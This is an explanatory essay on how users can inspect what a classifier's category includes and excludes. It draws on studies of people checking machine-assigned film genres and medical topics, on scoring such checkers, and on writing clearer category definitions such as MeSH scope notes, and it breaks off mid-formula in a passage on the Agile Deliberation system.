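# Scrutable Classifiers: How Users Can Inspect What a Category Includes and Excludes

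## What a classifier's category is and what it means to check a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from other mail, and the U.S. National Library of Medicine has begun to use machine learning to assign subject headings to articles in PubMed, its index of medical research. Most people who see a classifier's output did not help build it. They see an item and its assigned category, and sometimes they have reason to doubt that the category fits.

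To check whether a category fits an item, a user needs to know what the category covers, but the screen may show little more than its name. In 2021 the search engine Microsoft Academic offered the topic "Interface (Java)" to people who had searched for "document classification interface". Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) point out in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* that a user might well wonder whether the papers under that topic used the Java programming language or whether the system should have picked "User Interface" instead.

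*Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023), a study of people checking machine-assigned medical topics, describes a classifier as a function f that maps a document x to a category y. The y that the classifier assigns to a document is the target category. Qu and colleagues argue that people need help understanding x, which may be full of unfamiliar terms, and y, as well as f, the "black box".

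### Where the category comes from

People have to choose y, and they start well before training. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach stress in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that people define the task, produce the data and decide how to label it. A 2021 study of films by Qu and colleagues shows how much they decide. The researchers began with 42,303 Wikipedia plot summaries, labelled from a list of 364 genres. They kept the 30 most frequent genres because rarer ones had too few examples to train on. They then dropped 14 of the 30, including Short Film, Indie Film and Black & White, because they expected neither a person nor a machine to recognise these from a plot. The remaining 16 included Horror, Romance and Period Piece.

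For each genre they trained a separate classifier of a simple kind, logistic regression. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a summary, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(y | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on record which words the summary contains, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and b until the probabilities agree as closely as possible with the labels. A film gets the genre if its probability exceeds 0.5. Some interfaces display this probability as a confidence value.

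No definition of the genre enters this calculation anywhere. Whatever the classifier has picked up about period pieces, it picked up from films that somebody had labelled as period pieces. (Some newer classifiers do take a written definition as part of their input; whether they then apply it is a separate matter, and one that needs testing.)

The people who assign the labels and those who check the output still have, or should have, a definition to work from. Suppose whoever set up the category Period Piece wrote one. The scope of the category is the full set of films it is meant to cover. An inclusion criterion is a condition that counts towards placing an item in the category, for instance that most of the story takes place in a recognisable past era, whether the 1870s or the 1970s. An exclusion criterion keeps an item out even if it resembles members, for instance that a film made during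 the era it shows does not count. A 1944 drama about wartime London meets the inclusion criterion for anyone watching today, but the exclusion criterion removes it. A borderline case is an item close to the line between belonging and not belonging, such as a film that divides its time evenly between a present-day historian and the Victorian letters she reads. A codebook is a document that sets out such definitions for the people or models that assign labels.

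Scoring answers from a person or a machine requires a reference label, which is the label treated as correct. This label usually records what some people decided, which may not be the truth. *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of how social media posts express human values, tested a classifier that identifies whether a post is comprehensible enough to judge, using the majority view of three raters as the reference label. Of the posts the classifier marked as comprehensible, 72.1% were comprehensible by that standard. The figure rose to 81.3% on posts where all three raters agreed. Many of the classifier's apparent mistakes were posts on which the raters had split, and a person checking those predictions could also be marked wrong without having made a real mistake.

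### Three questions about a prediction

A user who checks a prediction may be asking whether the item belongs to the category, why the system put it there, or whether the category suits the user's purpose. These questions get confused with one another, but they require different information.

Whether the item belongs depends on x and y. Somebody who has read the plot summary and knows the film's release date and the scope of Period Piece can tell whether the film belongs without knowing anything about f. A prediction can therefore be correct even if the classifier reached it by luck.

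Why the system put an item in a category is a question about f, which a local or global explanation can help answer. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example by highlighting the sentences of a summary that contributed most to it. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all items. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a case, published by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, in which a global explanation was useful. In the 1990s researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model consisted of rules that people could read, and the researchers who read them found that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Asthma is actually a serious danger in pneumonia. Because doctors knew this, they sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where most did well, and those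 good outcomes were in the data.

Understanding f does not necessarily make a person better at judging whether its output is right. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe an experiment they ran with collaborators, in which people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a simple model's two features and their weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But showing the weights made people worse at noticing when a model had made a sizable mistake, probably because they had too much to take in. The task was to estimate a price, so it involved no category whose scope people could misread, but it shows that predicting a model's output and noticing its mistakes are separate skills.

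A category can be wrong for its purpose even when every prediction is correct. In the pneumonia data, the label recorded who died under the care the hospital actually gave, but the doctors wanted to know who would be in danger without that care. A classifier could predict the label perfectly, and doctors relying on it could still send the wrong patients home. Checking individual predictions against the recorded outcomes would not reveal this problem.

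Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the list of categories itself. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a position paper on automated fact-checking in medicine, compares the verdicts that different datasets allow. One dataset of COVID-19 claims has three: "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". The paper's own case study has six, including "partially supports", "partially refutes" and "inconclusive". If a claim says that a drug works, but trials found that it helps only the severely ill, "partially supports" clearly fits. With only the three verdicts, someone checking the prediction must force the claim into one of them, and may conclude that the classifier is wrong when the problem is the choice of categories.

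### What "scrutable" means

The word "scrutable" came to classifiers from software that keeps a profile of each user, which researchers call a user model. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that users should be able to inspect their own profiles. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) presented tools for building these profiles, used in coaching programs for a text editor and in a film adviser. The tools let people view their profiles and make sure they were correct.

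Seven years later, Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, imagined Jane, a reader of a personalised electronic newspaper. She may want to know how the newspaper inferred that she likes films about Flipper the dolphin, and her profile should let her trace this to the ratings she gave and the films she ordered. She may also need to know what a term in the system's vocabulary means, such as "Australian contemporary art-music composer". Scrutability therefore included questions about the meaning of categories early on. Kay's strongest reason for scrutability was that users should be able to feel in control.

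*How to give the user a sense of control*, an evaluation of an adaptive teaching system from the same university, found that participants could generally understand how the material adapted to them and how to change it, but serious difficulties remained. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (2018) recounts that later researchers broadened the meaning of scrutability from examining a model to examining and modifying it. In a lecture on the purposes of explanation, Tintarev (2023) says that scrutability allows users "to tell the system it is wrong".

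*Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) presents a film recommender of this kind, which describes a viewer's tastes in sentences, for example that she dislikes adventure films unless they are also thrillers. She can overrule any sentence, and the recommendations change at once. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) later argued for recommenders that work from profiles in ordinary language throughout.

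The meaning of "scrutable" became looser when researchers applied it to classifiers. Mandya, Siddharthan and Wyner (2016), in *Scrutable Feature Sets for Stance Classification*, used it to describe the features of a program that decides whether a post is for or against the issue under debate. In *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models* (2017), it means that engineers can find which inputs a model depends on and where small changes could make it fail. The 2021 film study by Qu and colleagues is closer to Kay's meaning, since it aims to let users see why an item got its category and reject the item if the evidence is weak.

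Balog and colleagues also distinguish transparency from justification, which matters for everything a classifier might display. Transparency gives an honest account of how the system reached its output, while a justification gives a plausible account that may have no connection with how the system works. They treat scrutability as a further property, the power to correct. Qu and colleagues cite this distinction but group scrutability with transparency, so "scrutable" comes to mean roughly "honestly explained" and no longer includes the power to correct.

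A scrutable classifier, in the fuller sense, gives users what they need to examine its predictions and dispute them. An honest account of f covers part of the examining. A definition of y seems worth keeping beside a prediction because it helps users dispute that prediction. If the classifier only adds up word weights, however, the definition may justify the output but doesn't explain how the classifier produced it.

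Jane is the authority on her own tastes, so she can overrule the newspaper without a definition. But someone who doubts that a film is a period piece can't settle the question just by disagreeing, because the category may be broader than he supposed. He needs a statement of what the category covers to support his objection.

### Scoring the person who checks

Suppose that a person goes through a set of predictions and accepts or rejects each one. Call the number of right predictions she accepts A and the number of wrong ones she accepts B. Let C be the right ones she rejects and D the wrong ones she rejects. "Right" here means that the prediction agrees with the reference label. A wrong one is a false positive, an item that the classifier wrongly placed in the category. Qu and colleagues measure such a person's decisions in four main ways:

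- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, (A + D) / (A + B + C + D).
- Precision is the share of her acceptances that were correct, A / (A + B).
- Recall is the share of the right predictions that she accepted, A / (A + C).
- Yes rate is the share of all predictions that she accepted, (A + B) / (A + B + C + D).

The yes rate ignores the reference labels, so it measures a person's tendency to say yes and does not by itself measure skill. Recall has a narrower meaning here than it does for a classifier. The person checking never sees the period pieces that the classifier missed, so they do not lower her recall.

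For example, a classifier might label 12 films Period Piece, 6 correctly and 6 incorrectly. Four of the correctly labelled films are set before 1900 and two in the 1970s. Three of the incorrectly labelled films are dramas made and set in the 1940s, and the other three are present-day stories with a castle or a museum. The checker sees each film's plot summary and year of release, but no definition of Period Piece.

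One reader takes "period piece" to mean any film that shows a bygone world, so he accepts all six correct films but also wrongly accepts the three 1940s dramas. Another reader thinks of corsets and carriages. She rejects all the incorrect films and accepts the four correct ones set before 1900, but she wrongly rejects the two set in the 1970s.

| Reader | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Yes rate |
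|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the category too widely | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 75% | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| Takes the category too narrowly | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 83% | 100% | 67% | 33% |

Both readers judged every film sensibly given how they understood the category. Each was wrong only about y, and their mistakes affect the scores in opposite ways. Reading the category too widely lowers precision and raises the yes rate above 50%, the correct rate here. Reading it too narrowly lowers recall and brings the yes rate below 50%. Accuracy falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which mistake a reader made. The narrow reader's accuracy is higher only because of how many films of each sort happened to be in the set.

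An average can hide that neither of these two readers knows what the category covers. If both were in one experiment, their mean yes rate would be 54%, which is close enough to 50% that the group would look well calibrated.

The inference from trace to cause is also weaker than it looks in the table, because people can say yes for reasons unrelated to scope. In the film study, Qu and colleagues showed 200 online workers sets of ten films, exactly half of them with a wrong prediction. (Each film carried two or three genres, and its prediction counted as right only if all of them were right.) Workers who saw only the plot summary accepted 73% of the predictions, almost the same yes rate as the wide reader's. Their recall was 81%, compared with his 100%, and their precision was 56%. Those figures are fairly close to the 73% recall and 50% precision expected from someone who accepted 73% of the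 predictions at random. Qu and colleagues conclude that the workers gave the system the benefit of the doubt. Accepting a system's prediction when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and it can raise the yes rate even of a person who knows the scope.

Telling the two apart requires looking at which wrong predictions a person accepted. The wide reader's errors are all old films about the time they were made, and a sentence stating the exclusion criterion should prevent these errors. Errors scattered across castles, museums and wartime dramas point more towards deference, and a better definition would probably do little to reduce them.

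## Why checkers need to understand the category: the study of medical topics

Going back over a person's mistakes with her is another way to find out whether she misread a category or trusted the system too much. Qu and colleagues did this in their 2023 study of medical topics and concluded that nobody can check predictions effectively without fully understanding the category's definition and scope. The interviews support a weaker version of that claim.

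### The task and the scores

Thirty people took part. All had or were working towards a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field, but only eight had a background in biomedical science. Eighteen came from information and library science. The researchers wanted to include novices because people also search PubMed for personal reasons.

Each participant judged 24 articles, 12 in each of two interfaces. The screen showed an article's title and abstract, a medical subject such as COVID-19, and a topic such as surgery. Participants knew that experts had assigned the subject by hand and that a machine had predicted the topic. They had to decide whether the article was about that topic within that subject. Six of the 12 predictions in each set were right, but nobody told the participants this.

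Both interfaces showed a short definition of the topic, and one also showed a confidence value and highlighted sentences. Half the participants started with the plain interface and half with the other. Each article appeared once in each interface.

Qu and colleagues chose the 12 topics from a list of 76. They left out topics that had too few articles to train a classifier on, were too general or abstract, or were close in meaning to one already chosen. This was a sensible way to keep the task manageable, but it also removed the pairs of topics that people would be most likely to confuse. People would probably misunderstand a topic's scope more often with the full list.

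| Measure | Plain interface | With confidence values and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.631 |
| Precision | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Recall | 0.683 | 0.717 |
| Yes rate | 0.583 | 0.586 |
| Time per article | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Participants' confidence (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |
| Understandability of the predictions (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 5.33 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.36 | 5.71 |

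The differences were statistically significant in the last four rows but not in the first four. Participants would have scored 50% by accepting every prediction, so 60% is a poor result for people who spent nearly two minutes on each abstract. The averages imply that participants accepted about 48% of the wrong predictions in the plain interface and about 46% with the added features.

The features made people feel that they understood the predictions much better, but they judged the predictions about as well as before. If people had been failing because they couldn't see why the system chose a topic, showing them the sentences behind the choice should have helped. Perhaps they lacked something else, such as knowledge of the articles and the topics. It's also possible that a percentage and some coloured sentences explain too little of f, or that 30 people were too few to reveal a modest benefit.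 We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, so the interviews matter.

### Reading, learning and deciding

At the end of the session, an interviewer asked each participant how she had approached the task. The interviewer then showed her some of her own decisions, right and wrong, and asked for her reasons without revealing the correct answers. Qu and colleagues identified three activities from these conversations: reading the abstract, learning what its terms and the topic meant, and deciding.

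All 30 participants looked for keywords as they read, including the topic's name, its synonyms, and words from the displayed definition. Twelve also looked for the article's main objective, often in the first and last lines of the abstract. Ten said they needed to understand the article in depth, because a keyword was not always enough to show that the topic fitted.

Participants learned about the topics in several ways. Nineteen said that the displayed definition clarified the topic and helped them think of keywords to look for. Seven looked up unfamiliar terms, mostly on Google. When highlighting was available, 16 used it to guide their learning. One of them noticed that "plasma" kept appearing in the most strongly highlighted sentences and concluded that the word was a good sign of hematology, the study of blood.

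People found it harder to disagree with the system than to agree with it. They agreed when something in the abstract matched their understanding of the topic, but before disagreeing they wanted proof that the article did not deal with the topic or dealt with something else. One participant, shown a COVID-19 article that the system had filed under surgery, rejected the topic with confidence only after discovering that the article was about teaching surgeons online during the pandemic.

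Deferring to the system and reading the category too broadly can both produce a high yes rate, and so can uneven standards of evidence. A checker who accepts an item because of a keyword but demands proof before rejecting one will accept too many, even if she doesn't particularly trust the system.

### The "mortality" mistake

Qu and colleagues trace the mistakes in the plain interface to two main sources, misunderstandings about the article and misunderstandings about the topic. Their example of the second is mortality, which as a medical topic means how many people in a population die from a given cause over a set period. The classifier wrongly filed under mortality an article that discussed interviews with suicide survivors, which do not measure how often people die. Some participants accepted the prediction simply because the article mentioned death.

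These participants had a definition on the screen. Some of them may not have read it, but participants' comments about how they used definitions suggest that they scanned them for keywords. Someone who reads the definition of mortality this way picks out "deaths", finds "death" in the abstract, and accepts the match without considering the part of the definition that makes mortality a measure.

Anyone who reads like this is also doing roughly what the classifier does. The classifiers in the study, like those in the film study, added up word weights without regard to context. When a keyword appeared only in a sentence about future research, the classifier counted it as evidence for the topic, and so did some participants. People who use the same method as the classifier are not much of a check on it.

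### The argument about x and y

The claim that people need help with the document x and the category y, as well as with the classifier f, grew out of these interviews. Qu and colleagues don't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. To judge whether an item belongs to a category, a person needs a criterion of membership.
2. The correct criterion is the category's scope.
3. Explaining how the classifier works does not supply the scope.
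4. The people who check predictions often don't know the scope already, and often don't understand the item either.
5. So a system meant to help people check its predictions must also help them learn about x and y.

**A person needs a criterion to judge whether something belongs to a category.** This is a conceptual claim that no experiment could overturn. Someone with no idea what counts for or against membership can only guess or defer, and is right only by luck. A person can have a criterion without being able to put it into words. An experienced medical librarian, for example, may recognise a mortality paper on sight but struggle to say how.

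**The criterion is the scope.** This claim is also conceptual, and close to true by definition. But the reference labels in the study were the topics recorded in PubMed, and whoever assigned them may have applied the topic a little differently from the short definition participants saw on the screen. A participant could therefore follow the definition faithfully and still lose a point.

**Explaining the classifier f does not explain the scope of its categories.** This is the most contestable step in the argument. It rests on the claim that a classifier of this kind treats words and categories as symbols without meaning. Qu and colleagues mention a model that predicts which trees cover a piece of forest but cannot teach its users how one species differs from another. Similarly, a list of the words that make the classifier more likely to label an article "mortality" does not include the fact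 that mortality is a measure.

But the participant who learned about plasma from an explanation of the classifier f did learn something about hematology, namely what f associates with the topic. If she looks for "plasma" the next time she checks a hematology prediction, she will be judging f's output by f's own rule, and she will tend to agree with it whether or not the rule is good.

She also drew a general lesson about plasma from one article. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a paper on helping people interpret explanations correctly, cites earlier research in which users formed beliefs about the whole model from explanations of single predictions, or read too much into highlighted features. Her lesson is reasonable, but a reader of the suicide article could just as easily have learned that "death" is a good sign of mortality.

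A study of loan decisions, which Qu and colleagues cite as further evidence, only weakly supports their claim that explanations help people learn about the category. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, showed 397 people cases in which a company had refused someone a loan. One group got no explanation. A second saw the factors that the system considered, such as income and credit history. A third also saw how the factors ranked by importance, and a fourth saw all of this plus three changes that would each have led to approval.

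The participants rated how adequate the information was and how trustworthy the system seemed. On a five-point scale, the average adequacy rating rose from 2.71 with no explanation to 3.68 with the fullest one. The participants weren't asked to work out which applicants would qualify, so these ratings reflect how informed they felt and can't show that anyone learned what the category covered.

In the written comments, 30% of the responses from the group without an explanation asked about the criteria behind the decision. Even some participants who had seen everything wanted to know "the thresholds that are required for a loan to be accepted".

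The claim that explaining f leaves the scope out does not hold in the loan case. A loan counts as approved because the company approved it, so the company's rule for approving loans is the scope of "approved", and a complete explanation of that rule would explain y. This would no longer be true if the category were "able to repay". Medical indexers decided what the topic "mortality" means, and nothing inside the classifier can change that, so the claim seems right for mortality and other categories whose scope was fixed independently of the classifier.

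**People often don't know the scope or understand the item.** This empirical claim rests on the interviews. It is plausible, and the mortality example is hard to explain otherwise, but Qu and colleagues don't report how many mistakes came from misreading the topic and how many from misreading the article. They also made the diagnosis themselves. Participants explained their reasons without knowing which answers were wrong, so they couldn't say that they had misunderstood the topic. And the researchers deliberately recruited people who would find some of the material difficult. Professional indexers would presumably have needed much less help.

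Participants could search the web, and some did. But a search for "mortality" may bring up its everyday sense, the fact that people die, which would confirm the mistake about the suicide article. Whoever maintains the category is better placed to explain what it covers, so the system should provide that explanation.

### The definition was already on the screen

The study did not test how a definition affects accuracy, because both interfaces displayed one. Testing this would have required another interface with no definition, or with a longer one. The 19 participants who said the definition helped may well have been right, and accuracy without it might have been lower than 60%.

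These results suggest that a definition of about a line is not enough to make people good at this task. People who had one accepted nearly half of the wrong predictions, and at least some of those errors were about scope. A longer definition might not have fixed them. A participant who didn't understand the abstract would have gained little from it, and one who only looked for keywords in the short definition might have done the same with a longer one.

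The design also made it hard to detect in the scores whether participants learned about the topics. Each set of 12 articles covered each of the 12 topics once, so a participant saw "mortality" once in each interface. What she learned the first time could help with at most one later article, which she saw in the other interface. For participants who began with highlighting, any such benefit would have raised their scores with the plain interface. A better test would give people many articles from the same category and ask them before and after what they think it covers.

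### Does a checker need to understand the category "fully"?

Users can classify some papers with only a rough idea of the category, so Qu and colleagues' claim that they must "fully understand" its definition and scope is too strong if taken literally. For example, anyone who roughly understands the topic of mortality can tell that it covers a paper reporting how many COVID-19 patients died in each region, but not a paper testing a sleep-tracking app. They can tell this even without knowing whether a forecast of future deaths would count.

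How much a checker needs to know about a topic depends on the article she is judging. Suppose she has narrowed the topic down to a few possible readings. If the article fits the topic under all of them or none of them, she can judge it without knowing which reading is correct. Otherwise, she needs to learn more, but only about the difference that affects this article. She would need to rule out every reading but one only if she had to judge every possible article.

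All this assumes that the correct reading is among those she is considering. Someone who takes mortality to mean anything connected with death will find the suicide article clear, so she will have no reason to go back to the definition. This makes a confident misreading more dangerous than partial knowledge, which is fine as long as what she does know is correct.

It would be more defensible to claim that a checker needs to know enough about the scope to decide whether the item in front of her belongs, and to notice when she can't. This still justifies helping people learn about y, but the help should show a person with a wrong idea of the category the cases where that idea fails. She may never get to those cases if they are buried in a complete account of the scope.

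### Leaving the decision to the system

Some people don't need to judge whether a paper belongs in a category. Someone who searches PubMed for papers on COVID-19 mortality may just want a decent list. If the classifier is right nine times out of ten, she is better off accepting its labels than spending two minutes on every abstract. She only needs to know when to rely on the system.

The objection seems correct for that user. But the figure of nine in ten comes from comparing predictions with labels assigned by people who knew the scope, so somebody still has to understand the category, even if the searcher doesn't. The searcher also needs to be told the figure. The participants in the medical-topic study weren't, and since half the predictions they saw were wrong, always deferring would have been no more accurate than tossing a coin.

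A few participants deferred to the system when they were extremely unsure, usually because the topic was unfamiliar or the abstract was complex. Two said they had relied on the confidence value and one on the highlighting. One participant deferred only when the system was "convincing", meaning that it showed a high confidence value and highlighted many sentences. People should decide when to defer based on how reliable the system is, and how convincing it looks is a poor guide to that.

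People who know little about a question may also be the worst at deciding when to defer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers to problems were correct and reported whether they could have solved the problems themselves. In the condition where the AI's answer came with points for and against it, the rate of false trust (judging a wrong answer to be correct) was 28.6% among people who knew how to solve the problem, 35.7% among those who thought they might solve it with time, and 45.9% among those who did not know how.

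Knowledge alone was not enough in the same comparison, since people who knew how to solve the problem still trusted more than a quarter of the wrong answers. An explanation can also help someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. People who had no idea how to solve the problem did much better with a two-sided explanation than with the answer alone. The tasks were problems to solve, and people sorted themselves into the groups, so these figures apply only loosely to categories.

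Knowing nothing about a claim does not necessarily make people defer to an AI. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who knew nothing about a claim agreed with the AI two to four percentage points more often than people who knew something, but the difference was not significant. This result concerns familiarity with the claim and leaves open whether people understood the verdicts they were checking.

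Deferring to the classifier also doesn't help someone who wants to dispute a label. If the researcher who wrote the suicide study found it filed under mortality, the classifier's average accuracy would give her no grounds for having it moved.

### What users ask for

The evidence is mixed on whether users ask for knowledge of x and y, partly because researchers have questioned very different groups of people.

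Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers one that places students in courses. The researchers sorted the information they wanted into 12 kinds. The most frequently mentioned was material from outside sources that they trusted, such as PubMed, practice guidelines and state teaching standards, which they used to judge the system's output. This fits the idea that checking requires a criterion that doesn't come from the classifier. (The mock-up on the screen included a search bar that connected to such sources, which may have put the idea into people's heads.)

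None of the 12 kinds is a definition of the output itself. This is unsurprising, because professionals who work with a category every day already know what it means. A doctor knows what a dose of penicillin is, and a teacher knows the courses at her school. They want evidence about the case. The people who need to learn what a category means are mainly those from outside the field, like many participants in the medical-topic study.

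People get stuck on vocabulary in ordinary software. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 people what had confused or frustrated them about the programs they had used most recently. The questions didn't mention explanations, to avoid prompting them. The answers contained 315 needs for explanation, half of which concerned how to do something with the program. Knowledge of the subject matter was the issue in 27 (8.6%), and 13 of those were about terminology, such as a setting called "experimental sharpening". Algorithms were the issue in 15 (4.8%).

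Few of these programs were classifiers, and the numbers are small. But when nobody steered people towards algorithms, they asked what a term meant about as often as they asked how an algorithm worked. Most research on explaining AI, however, has concentrated on the algorithm.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a 2022 study in which non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and wanted to ask the system their own questions in conversation. A conversation would at least let them ask what "mortality" covers, which they can't do with a highlighted sentence. It would help only if the system could base its answers on the category's actual scope.

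### The activities that the interface left unsupported

Qu and colleagues end by listing things that participants tried to do with little help from the interface, such as finding their way around an abstract. Medical abstracts usually move from a research question through methods and results to future directions, and participants sometimes used this order to decide where to look. A tool could label these parts to help users find the one that matters most, which is the results for "drug effects" and the methods for "therapy". The labels would also show when a keyword appears only in the plans for future research and so should not be counted.

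Participants also struggled with topics that have no clear vocabulary of their own, such as drug effects. Qu and colleagues propose no tool for this problem and call for research into the strategies people use. It may be the hardest problem on the list, since everyone in the study relied on keywords to some extent and such topics lack them.

To support learning, they want users to have easy access to definitions of technical terms, especially terms that help predict the category. They also want users to be able to compare articles that the classifier labels with high confidence to borderline ones, where its confidence is near 50%. A borderline article in this sense isn't necessarily close to the edge of the topic, since a doctor may find it easy to classify.

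Eighteen participants struggled with articles that had a confidence value near 50% and few highlighted sentences, and the system gave them almost no help with these. The proposal is to show missing evidence, for example by telling the user that an article is borderline because certain words do not appear in it. This could give people the negative evidence they had struggled to find, but it could also encourage them to keep matching keywords, which is how some of them got mortality wrong.

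The argument was that users must know the inclusion and exclusion criteria, but the proposals don't include a fuller written statement of the category's scope. To help users learn about the topic itself, the proposals offer example articles chosen by the classifier's confidence. Users would have to infer the criteria from these examples, and they might infer the classifier's version of them.

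## Written definitions with inclusion and exclusion criteria

Users would have less to infer from examples if the people who maintain a category wrote down its criteria. A one-line definition leaves out most of these criteria. A usable entry has five parts: a core statement, inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria, the name of the category people most easily confuse with this one, and a rule for doubtful cases.

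The core statement gives the general idea, such as that a period piece is a film set mostly in a recognisable past era. The criteria address mistakes people are likely to make with the core statement alone. For example, people who associate the genre with corsets and carriages need an inclusion criterion that covers the 1970s, and people who accept every old film need an exclusion criterion for films made during the era they show. Writers can keep the entry short by starting from mistakes people actually make, and outsiders can be a good source of these. *DynamicLabels* (Park, Ko et al., 2024) collected crowd workers' feedback on draft sets of categories, which helped practitioners notice conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked.

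An item is easier to reject when the definition names the category most easily confused with the one being defined. Participants in the medical-topic study wanted proof that an article was about something else before they disagreed with the system, and that proof is easier to find when they know what the other topic is likely to be. Sometimes no existing category suits the rejected items. Kawabe and Sugano (2024), in *DuetML*, imagine a user who trains a program to recognise edible plants with only two categories, "Edible" and "Non-Edible", so the program has to put a picture of a lion in one of them. The user could fix this by adding a third category, "Non-Plant", but not by redefining "Edible".

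The rule for doubtful cases covers what to do when the criteria don't settle whether an item belongs, such as leaving it out or asking a second person. The right default depends on whether it is worse to miss an item or to include one that doesn't belong. A viewer browsing period pieces loses little if one film is missing, but a researcher collecting every paper on deaths from a drug would rather look through some irrelevant papers than miss a relevant one.

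### The official entry for "mortality"

NLM, the U.S. National Library of Medicine, publishes an entry for each term in Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary that it uses to index articles. Mortality, the topic that some participants misread, is a subheading. As Web of Knowledge's *Searching the MeSH Thesaurus (Qualifiers)* explains, searchers can add a subheading to a subject to narrow their search, and its scope note defines it or gives advice on using it. The entry in NLM's *mortality MeSH Qualifier Data 2025* (2025) contains most of the five parts:

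| Part | What the entry for "mortality" contains |
|---|---|
| Core statement | Mortality statistics for human and veterinary diseases |
| Inclusion criteria | Deaths from medical procedures, treated statistically; survival |
| Exclusion criterion | A death in a specific case |
| Nearest confusable category | Fatal Outcome |
| Rule for doubtful cases | None, though the entry refers indexers to a manual |

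MeSH also has a subject heading called Mortality, which NLM's *Mortality MeSH Descriptor Data 2026* (2026) defines in one line as "All deaths reported in a given population." A checker with only this line could argue either way about including a report on one patient who died after an operation. One patient isn't a population, but she belonged to one and somebody reported her death. The subheading's scope note excludes the report and assigns it to Fatal Outcome.

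The scope note is less helpful for the article that misled participants, the one about interviews with suicide survivors. The note's exclusion criterion concerns a death in a specific case, which the interviews weren't about. Only the word "statistics" in the core statement excludes the article. A checker who scans for keywords might take the mention of "survival" as a reason to include it.

NLM draws the distinction that those participants missed, but in other entries. NLM's *Fatal Outcome MeSH Descriptor Data 2026* (2026) contrasts an individual's death from disease with death as a bodily event and with mortality as a statistical concept. NLM's *Death MeSH Descriptor Data 2026* (2026) also warns indexers not to confuse death with mortality. The subheading's own entry never mentions the heading Death, so a user who opened only that entry would not see the warning. An interface that displays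 NLM's definitions would do better to include the warnings from neighbouring entries and to rewrite them, since NLM wrote them for trained indexers and they are full of abbreviations.

### The clarity test

Fatal Outcome covers deaths in a single case report or "a limited number of patients". The word "limited" leaves unclear whether the category includes a paper that follows 12 patients, five of whom died.

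Decision analysts check wording of this kind with the clarity test, which Ronald Howard described in 1988. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact, past, present and future, but has no judgement of her own. A category is clear enough if she could say whether an item belongs without asking what the definition means. The criterion fails this test because she would know what happened to each of the 12 patients but would still have to ask how many patients count as "limited".

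A corrected version might read: "Use Fatal Outcome if the paper follows fewer than ten patients and at least one died. Use mortality if it follows ten or more and reports how many died." (Ten is only for illustration.) The clairvoyant can now file the paper under mortality without asking any questions.

A criterion can pass the test and still be wrong. If only nine people have ever had a disease, a paper reporting that six of them died gives a valid mortality statistic, but the repaired rule would put it under Fatal Outcome. NLM may have preferred a vague phrase and the judgement of trained indexers to a clear rule that sometimes gives silly results. That choice is much less attractive when the people checking are untrained.

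The clairvoyant also knows more than any checker, so a criterion that depends on the full paper can pass the test and still be useless to someone who has only the abstract. It helps to ask the question again about a person who knows only what is on the screen.

### Working out a definition from doubtful images

No institution has the authority to define "healthy food" or "cool" the way one defines "mortality". For such categories, Curran, Moore and colleagues (2012) treat each user's own definition as the standard, even though it may be vague. In *Towards Recognizing "Cool"*, they asked 12 people what made cars in photographs look cool, cute or classic, and people mentioned nearly three times as many visual properties for "cool" as for "cute".

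In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) built a system that helps a person work out such a definition. They modelled it on professional content moderators, who usually sketched a definition and then looked for images that were hard to classify under it. For example, moderators defining "beautiful images" contrasted city parks with factories, then had to reconsider when they found an industrial site remodelled into a park.

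With "healthy food" as the category, the system works like this:

1. The user gives a name and a short description. If the idea has several components, a language model splits it into two or three simpler ones.
2. The model proposes subcategories, such as smoothies, raw ingredients, or people shopping for food, and the system finds images of each. The user decides whether each subcategory counts for membership, counts against it, or doesn't matter. Her choices make up the first definition.
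3. The model suggests searches for doubtful images, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise. The system collects the results, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by visual features.
4. The system picks a group and draws from it a small batch of images that are doubtful for the same reason. The user labels each one and compares her label with the classifier's answer and stated reason. Where they disagree, she writes a short explanation, for example that a salad has too much cream.
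5. The model writes several revised definitions. The system tries each one as the classifier's instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with the user's labels from all rounds. She can edit it by hand before the next batch.

To choose a group in step 4, the system gives each one the score

average usefulness so far + β√(log t / n)

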